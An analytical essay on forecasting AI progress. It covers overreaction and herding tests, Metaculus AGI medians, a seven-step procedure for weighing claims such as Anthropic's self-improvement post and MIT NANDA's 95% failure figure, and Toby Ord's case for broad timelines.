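Bordalo and colleagues explain individual overreaction with diagnostic expectations, the theory that people exaggerate the probability of whatever the latest news has made more likely. Such beliefs contain a "kernel of truth" because the news did point in that direction. For example, a disappointing model makes it somewhat more likely that AI has stalled, but a person with diagnostic expectations treats a stall as much more likely than the evidence warrants.

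The number θ measures the exaggeration. It is zero for a rational forecaster, and Bordalo and colleagues estimate that it averages about 0.5, meaning that forecasts react 50% more strongly than they should. One can represent this in the odds form of Bayes' rule by raising the likelihood ratio to the power 1 + θ. With θ at 0.5, a ratio of 1.5 becomes about 1.84, and a reader who starts at 40% moves to 55% instead of 50%.

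The theory doesn't fit every series, since individuals underreacted when they forecast unemployment and short-term interest rates. Another weakness is that the 22 series overlap. Several track similar interest rates, and four subjects appear in two surveys. Recording errors could also look like overreaction, because a forecast entered too high makes both the upward revision and the overshoot look larger. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by comparing revisions to a forecast for one quarter with errors in the forecast for another, and still found overreaction.

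Jeff Fuhrer, in a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found instead that individuals significantly underreact to new information. He used surveys of American consumers and of professional forecasters in America and Europe. One of those surveys was also a main source for Bordalo and colleagues, so different subjects can't fully explain the disagreement. It is therefore too early to assume that individual AI forecasters overreact just because some economists do. It is safer to conclude that a slow-moving average forecast doesn't prove that the individual forecasters are cautious.

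### A test for herding

Agreement alone can't show that forecasters are herding, so *Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) proposes a test that compares each forecast with both the existing consensus and the outcome.

If a forecaster reports what the evidence suggests, the outcome should be as likely to land above the forecast as below it, whatever others have said. Herding pulls the forecast toward the consensus. Suppose the consensus for a benchmark score is 60% and a forecaster's own evidence points to 75%, but she says 65% to avoid standing out. The outcome will then usually be above 65%. If her evidence had pointed to 45% and she had said 55%, it would usually be below 55%. The test averages two frequencies:

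> *S* = ½ × [share of forecasts above the consensus that prove too high + share of forecasts below the consensus that prove too low]

An *S* of 0.5 means no herding, a lower value means herding, and a higher value means forecasters exaggerate their differences from the consensus. Averaging protects the test against a surprise that affects everyone. If an unexpected setback makes 70% of the forecasts above the consensus too high but only 30% of those below it too low, *S* is still 0.5.

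Bernhardt and colleagues found that financial analysts tended to exaggerate their differences when forecasting company earnings. Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2008) used the same test in *Do German security analysts herd?* and found the same tendency in Germany. But Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, concluded that analysts do herd when they recommend shares. Their evidence was that share prices react more strongly when a new recommendation moves away from the consensus, as if investors knew that analysts prefer to stay close to it. They also found more herding at larger brokerages.

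Members of the same profession may therefore herd in one kind of statement and not in another. An earnings forecast is soon scored, so an analyst can win attention with a bold forecast that proves right, while a recommendation is harder to prove wrong. If that explains the difference, AI commentators might stay closer to the prevailing mood in vague verdicts than in numerical forecasts, but this test doesn't work on verdicts that have no measurable outcome.

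### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus's users have forecast the arrival of AGI on both its easier and its stricter question for years. Wiblin gives the stricter question's median date for the start of 2025 and for January 2026, and Metaculus's own pages supply the later figures. The last column below turns each stricter median into a probability of arrival by the end of 2030, on the simplifying assumption that the chance of arrival is the same every year:

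| When people forecast | Easier question | Stricter question | Implied chance of the stricter one by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | – | July 2031 | 47% |
| Late January 2026 | – | November 2033 | 35% |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 38% |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 39% |
| Late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 51% |

The stricter median moved 28 months later during 2025 and the first weeks of 2026, then 36 months earlier over the next nine months. It ended up only eight months earlier than it started, which looks like a clear case of people overreacting in both directions.

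Part of the first move, of 28 months, would have happened without any bad news. If the yearly chance of arrival were constant, the median would have slipped by about 13 months because that much time had passed without AGI. But a constant chance would mean that users had given 2025 a probability of about 10%, which seems high for a question that also requires advanced robots. If they had given 2025 only 3% and each year around 2031 about 6%, ruling out 2025 would have moved the median by only three months. So something else, whether evidence or mood, has to explain between 15 and 25 of the 28 months.

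The swings look much smaller as probabilities. The implied chance of arrival by the end of 2030 fell from 47% to 35%, then rose to 51%, a total movement of about 0.03. A rational forecaster who started at 47% would expect a movement of 0.25 by the deadline, and could make swings at least as large as these more than half the time. The swings would be bigger if users' dates were more tightly bunched. If the dates followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years, the probability would fall from 45% to 24% and then rise to 51%, a movement of about 0.08, which is still unremarkable.

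These five readings therefore don't show whether Metaculus's users overreacted in 2025 or 2026. They leave out any swings between the dates shown, and a crowd's median, unlike one person's belief, can change because different people answer, even if nobody has learned anything.

Between late June and late July 2026, the median for the easier question moved two months later, while the median for the stricter one moved about four months earlier. By October both medians were much earlier. A shift of a few months is small compared with the three-year range Metaculus showed for the easier question in October, and a handful of users could have caused it.

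The two forecasts can also reasonably move in opposite directions, because only the stricter question requires robotics and each date depends on whichever requirement takes longest. If robots are the main obstacle, a breakthrough in mathematics would hardly affect the stricter date. A better robot could bring that date forward without changing the easier question's date.

Some requirements may also depend on people outside AI research. Even a capable model can't pass the stricter question's two-hour Turing test unless somebody recruits judges and runs the test. If organisers lose interest, the forecast could move to a later date even while models improve. How much these medians reveal about the pace of AI therefore depends on which requirement users expect to be met last, and on whether Metaculus has changed the wording in the meantime.

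The longer history raises the opposite worry, that forecasts move too little. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts on questions like these have shortened from roughly 50 years to about five, even where robotics is among the requirements. They consider the shift toward earlier dates across surveys, forecasting platforms and computing-based models a stronger signal than any single method could give. But if forecasters could have predicted that their forecasts would keep getting earlier, they should have changed them sooner. A long drift in one direction may mean that they underreacted for years, or that they reasoned well and AI progress repeatedly surprised them. One question's forecast history isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

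### What a proper test would need

No one appears to have published an excess-movement, error-on-revision or herding test of AGI timelines. Error-on-revision and herding tests can't work yet because they need outcomes. An excess-movement test could start before AGI arrives, but it needs better data than a series of median dates.

The most useful record would contain each forecaster's probabilities for fixed deadlines, the time of every change, and the exact wording of the question. It would also need many separate questions. A question that starts at 50% should produce an average movement of 0.25 by the time it has an answer, so reaching the recommended total of 3 would take at least 12 such questions. Questions that start at 10% should average only 0.09 each, so it would take at least 34 of them. Thousands of forecasters answering a single question wouldn't be enough, because one surprising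 AI model could change all their forecasts on the same day.

Questions about benchmarks, company revenue and model releases could fill the gap. They would also suit the error-on-revision test if people forecast the same result several times. Benchmark forecasts have more often been too low than too high, but that alone doesn't show underreaction to news, because a forecaster can start too low and still respond correctly to each new result. To show underreaction, the test would have to find that forecasts which had just risen were still too low.

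Such questions could provide indirect evidence about AGI forecasts. The volunteers who revised their forecasts too much on some geopolitical questions tended to do the same on others. If that also holds for AI, a person who overreacts to every release when forecasting benchmark scores probably overreacts when forecasting AGI. Researchers would have to check this, because news about AGI is harder to interpret.

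Few commentators publish forecasts that could go into such a record. Ryan Greenblatt did when he lowered his estimate from 25% to 15% after GPT-5. The movement was 0.01 and the uncertainty fell by 0.06. One revision can't show whether he reacts too much or too little, but a few dozen on different questions could. The same calculation isn't possible for a columnist who wrote in spring that AGI was close and in autumn that AI had hit a wall, because neither statement gives a probability.

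## A procedure for weighing a new claim

Most AI news reaches readers as a single claim in a headline, with no probability attached. To keep a record that the tests above could check, a reader has to decide how far each claim should move them. These seven steps put the necessary checks in order:

1. Name the quantity claimed.
2. Trace the claim to its first observation and count the independent sources.
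3. Ask what would probably have appeared if the claim were false.
4. Compare the result with a forecast or trend that somebody fixed beforehand.
5. Check the measure and who ran it.
6. Choose the size of the update.
7. Write down what would reverse it.

Two widely quoted claims, one hopeful and one gloomy, show how the steps work. Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude writes over 80% of the code the company merges and proposed a better research direction than Anthropic's staff in 64% of test cases. *The GenAI Divide* (2025) states that 95% of organisations get no return from generative AI. It comes from MIT NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that develops ways for AI agents to find and work with one another.

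### Name the quantity

Anthropic's 80% figure is the share of lines merged into production that the company can trace to Claude. It was in the low single digits before February 2025. The figure may be slightly low, because the tracking has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. But it is a share of lines rather than of work. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Twenty percent of that is 1.6 times the 2024 amount, so the lines not credited to Claude could still exceed an engineer's earlier output. Much of Claude's code is probably in addition to what people would have written. For example, in April Claude made over 800 fixes that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

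Faster coding also speeds up research by less than the coding figures suggest. If coding is a share *c* of the work and becomes *s* times as fast, then:

> overall speed = 1 / (1 − *c* + *c*/*s*)

If coding takes 40% of researchers' time and becomes eight times as fast, research as a whole becomes about 1.5 times as fast. Even instant coding would make research only about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic mentions this rule, known as Amdahl's law, and says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

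MIT NANDA uses its 5% for several different quantities. In one place it is the share of organisations that get any return, in another the share of pilot projects that earn millions, and in a third the share of custom AI tools that reach production. The figures behind the last of these are the most informative:

| Stage reached with custom or task-specific AI tools | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
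| Evaluated one | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 20% |
| Put one into production | 5% |

The 95% therefore includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. Wiblin points out that a quarter of those that did run one succeeded. The table also leaves out general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which nearly 40% of organisations had deployed. Workers at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs.

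### Trace the claim and count the sources

Anthropic's post attracted plenty of coverage, including an article in Scientific American, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* and Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. All three rely on the post, so they count as one source. The headline on Nolan's article also describes Anthropic as urging a global pause, but the company wrote that it would be good to have the option of one.

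The post opens with METR's time horizons and other public benchmarks, which aren't new evidence for the many readers who had already taken them into account. METR's November assessment was a second source, but not a fully independent one, because it used Anthropic's internal data.

The 95% figure changed as it spread. On 18 August 2025, Estrada (2025) wrote in Fortune, in *MIT report*, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, although the original statement was mostly about firms that had never run a pilot. According to Sanders, in *Why to be Skeptical of the MIT Report Headlines*, the study could not be found when that story appeared, and academics were still asking for a copy days later. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) lists similar headlines from Forbes and Inc. that week.

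Two months later, Smith (2025) described a conference panel that took a 95% failure rate as its starting point and defended failure as a way to learn. In autumn 2026, The Business Times used the figure as evidence that AI adoption stops and starts. It restored the word "organisations" and added that they had seen no return after six months, but it didn't describe the sample or define success. PPC Land's *MIT reveals 95% of GenAI initiatives fail* dates the fieldwork to January to June 2025, so the data was more than a year old when The Business Times used it and predated the coding agents that had changed programmers' minds.

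None of these repetitions added a new observation. In October 2025, a separate study by Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, reported that 75% of enterprises already had a positive return on generative AI. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) describes how people shared each result as if it settled the question. Both results could be accurate, since a firm may profit from ordinary chatbots without putting a custom tool into production.

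### Ask what would have appeared if the claim were false

Anthropic's 64% comes from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher took a direction that turned out badly. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

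A model with much worse judgement than the researchers could have scored 64% on this test, because the test covers only moments when the researcher chose badly. Suppose researchers choose a good direction 90% of the time, a model does so 64% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the researcher chooses badly, the model still chooses well, and so beats the researcher, 64% of the time.

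Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that rate also applied to Mythos Preview, the model with the 64% score, its overall score would depend on how often researchers go wrong:

| Share of moments when the researcher chooses badly | Model's suggestion better overall |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24% |
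| 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 68% | 50% |

Researchers would have to choose badly about two-thirds of the time for the model's ideas to be better more than half the time. The improvement between models is more informative, because they all faced the same 129 moments. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51%, so Mythos Preview did better on about 17 more of those moments.

Anthropic's most striking results would also be likely whether or not AI was close to directing research. Mythos Preview made code that trains a small model run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. In a safety experiment, Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two researchers working for about a week, although the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. In both cases, people chose the problem and how to score it.

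The same question weakens the gloomy claim. MIT NANDA counted a custom tool as successful only if users or executives described a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so, as BigDATAwire notes, pilots with smaller benefits counted as failures. Wiblin also says the window for success was six months, but MIT NANDA found that large firms took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use. A large firm adopting a useful tool on a normal schedule could therefore have counted as a failure. Even if AI were eventually going to pay off for most companies, a survey like this in early 2025 would probably have found few successes.

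### Compare the result with an earlier forecast or trend

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of Claude's share of Anthropic's code to compare with the 80% figure. The ECI offers an indirect check. While the share rose from a few percent to over 80%, the record ECI score among public models kept rising at about the same rate as it had since reasoning models appeared. That counts against a large speed-up before June, though it can't rule out one that would reach released models later. Anthropic also forecast, in terms others can check, that if the trend held, tasks taking a skilled person days could come within reach in 2026 and tasks taking weeks in 2027.

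Wiblin compared the year's news with what he had expected. Useful agents had arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed, so they shortened his timeline. METR's time horizons had doubled every four months, which was impressive but expected, so that didn't shorten it.

Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) gives two figures to compare with the 95%. The consulting firm Capgemini found in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and S&P Global found in 2025 that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects before production. The three studies define failure too differently to show a trend. AI projects seem to be getting worse if Capgemini's 88% is compared with the 95%, but better if it is compared with the matching figure, the 75% failure rate among organisations that ran pilots.

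### Check the measure and who ran it

Anthropic chose the cases, supplied the model and used another copy of its model as the judge. A Claude judge might prefer suggestions that sound like Claude's, although the 20% result shows that it didn't do so automatically. With 129 cases, chance alone gives the 64% a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. A Claude judge also found that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

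Tom's Hardware wondered whether the post was marketing. Anthropic sells Claude, but it also published the 20% result in a footnote and warned that the 64% was not a like-for-like comparison. Both admissions make the rest of the post somewhat more believable.

MIT NANDA's sample was larger in some respects than its critics implied. According to PPC Land, it comprised over 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, and a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences. Estrada instead reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. But Futuriom found no explanation of how MIT NANDA had calculated the 95% figure. If it came from the 52 organisations, the remaining 5% would be two or three of them. Three successes in 52 are compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 16%.

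The study's numbers also conflict. MIT NANDA reports that about 67% of tools from outside partners reached deployment, compared with about 33% of tools built in-house. Those rates would put overall deployment at a third or more of all attempts, which is inconsistent with both 5% and 25%. Elsewhere it presents nearly the same two numbers as shares of all deployments, which is a different measure. Fortune then reported that in-house tools succeeded "one-third as often" as bought ones, which would be about 22%, not 33%.

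The researchers had a stake in the result too. They blamed the failures on tools that don't remember or learn, and listed NANDA among the technologies that would help. Wiblin writes that all the researchers were developing or selling the kind of technology they recommended. But they did not conclude that AI was useless. They wrote that model quality didn't seem to be causing the failures, and described companies saving millions of dollars a year.

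### Choose the size of the update

A likelihood ratio needs a claim that could turn out false by a certain date. Anthropic's post bears on whether AI will be able to carry out AI research without human direction by the end of 2028. Suppose a reader starts at 20%. The 95% figure bears on whether most companies that use generative AI for two years will see no measurable return from it, and the reader starts that claim at 40%. The starting points and the ratios below are judgements, not measurements:

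| Claim | Start | Low ratio | Middle ratio | High ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research without human direction by the end of 2028 | 20% | 1.1, giving 22% | 1.5, giving 27% | 3, giving 43% |
| No measurable return for most companies after two years | 40% | 0.8, giving 35% | 1.2, giving 44% | 2, giving 57% |

The low ratio for Anthropic's post fits the view that the company would have had similar results to publish even if full automation were decades away, because models train so heavily on code. The high ratio fits the view that the gains on open-ended tasks and research decisions are early signs of the missing judgement. A reader who would change their plans at a one-in-three chance needs a ratio of at least 2, so readers within this range can disagree about what to do. But reaching 70% would take a ratio above 9, and nothing in the post comes close to justifying a ratio that high.

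For the MIT NANDA study, the range of ratios includes 1, so careful readers could disagree even about which way to change their minds. Someone who takes the 95% as a fair measure of serious attempts should become more pessimistic. But a reader who focuses on the pilots may be impressed that a quarter met a strict standard within six months, which would be surprising if most companies were never going to benefit. Under either reading, the ratio is close to 1 for a third claim, that AI models have stopped improving, because the study didn't compare models over time.

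### Write down what would reverse it

The last step is to record, before the next round of news, which results would undo the update. For the research claim, the reader might write:

- Return to 20% or below if the ECI record is still rising by no more than 14 points a year at the end of 2027, although Claude writes nearly all of Anthropic's code.
- Rise above 50% if human judges, who don't know which suggestion is whose, prefer the model's next step more than half the time at moments chosen at random.

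For the claim about companies, a survey of randomly chosen firms that have used AI for at least two years would help most. The reader might lower the probability they give the claim to 15% if more than half the firms report a measurable gain, and raise it to 70% if fewer than a fifth do. Choosing these numbers in advance matters more than their exact values, since almost any result can seem to confirm a view if the reader sets the standard afterward.

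### Toby Ord's case for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should have broad timelines, with probability spread over a wide range of dates, rather than short or long ones. One reason is that well-informed people disagree, and a narrow range leaves little room for the possibility that some of them understand the matter better. The other is that many of them have broad ranges themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known forecasters of early AGI, considered 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gave such AI only a 27% chance of arriving by then, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

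Ord's median date for "transformative" AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. He means AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. A mayor shouldn't ignore a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year, and Ord likewise doesn't treat his uncertainty as permission to choose a convenient date. It calls for plans that would work across the range. For example, a book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive sooner, so writing one keeps about 80% of its expected value.

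Disagreement among experts is a weaker reason to give a broad range of dates when the experts mean different things by AGI or have copied one another. But in 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, all forecast the same milestone, the date when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, though each gave a wide range and the ranges overlapped a good deal.

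A broad range also protects against changes of mood. Suppose a reader gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving before 2030, 40% in the 2030s and 35% later. Two independent pieces of good news each favour the earliest period over the others by a ratio of 1.5:

| | Before 2030 | 2030s | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| After one piece of news | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| After two | 43% | 30% | 27% |

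A reader who reports only the most likely period would say "2030s" after one piece of news and "before 2030" after two, which makes a moderate shift look like a reversal. After the second piece, the later periods still have a combined probability of 57%. Two equally strong pieces of bad news would return the probabilities to their starting values.

### Missing a real change in trend

A range from three years to a hundred is very hard to prove wrong, and someone who moves a few points at a time may be slow to notice when the pace really changes. This habit has served AI forecasters poorly. In 2022, they badly underestimated scores in competition mathematics. Wiblin quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works on governance for the US government, as writing in March 2026 that there were no longer strong quantitative signs against transformative AI arriving soon. If he is right, someone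 who waits for overwhelming evidence could notice too late.

Bayes' rule allows fast updating, though, and a threshold set in advance can help a reader recognise strong evidence. Suppose METR's time horizon has been doubling every seven months, and a reader gives a 20% chance that it now doubles every four. Over a year, the horizon should grow about 3.3-fold at the old pace and eightfold at the new one. The reader decides beforehand to count growth of more than fivefold as a change. If measurement error puts the result on the wrong side of that line 10% of the time under either trend, a result above the line has a likelihood ratio of 90/10, or 9, and should move the reader from 20% to 69% at once.

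Thresholds work only for changes that someone thought to measure. A threshold of 40 hours would have been useless on METR's earlier set of tasks, which couldn't give reliable readings above 16 hours. A model that suddenly became good at running a business might not cross any threshold on a coding test. Watching more measures helps but produces more false alarms. If a reader sets ten independent thresholds, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 65%.

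A reader who sets a threshold also has to decide which estimate counts. METR's central estimate of Anthropic's speed-up fell just short of the company's threshold for extra precautions, but the top of METR's range was well past it. Waiting for the central estimate to cross the threshold will sometimes make the response late, while responding as soon as the top of the range crosses it will often lead to false alarms. Which mistake is worse depends on what the response involves.
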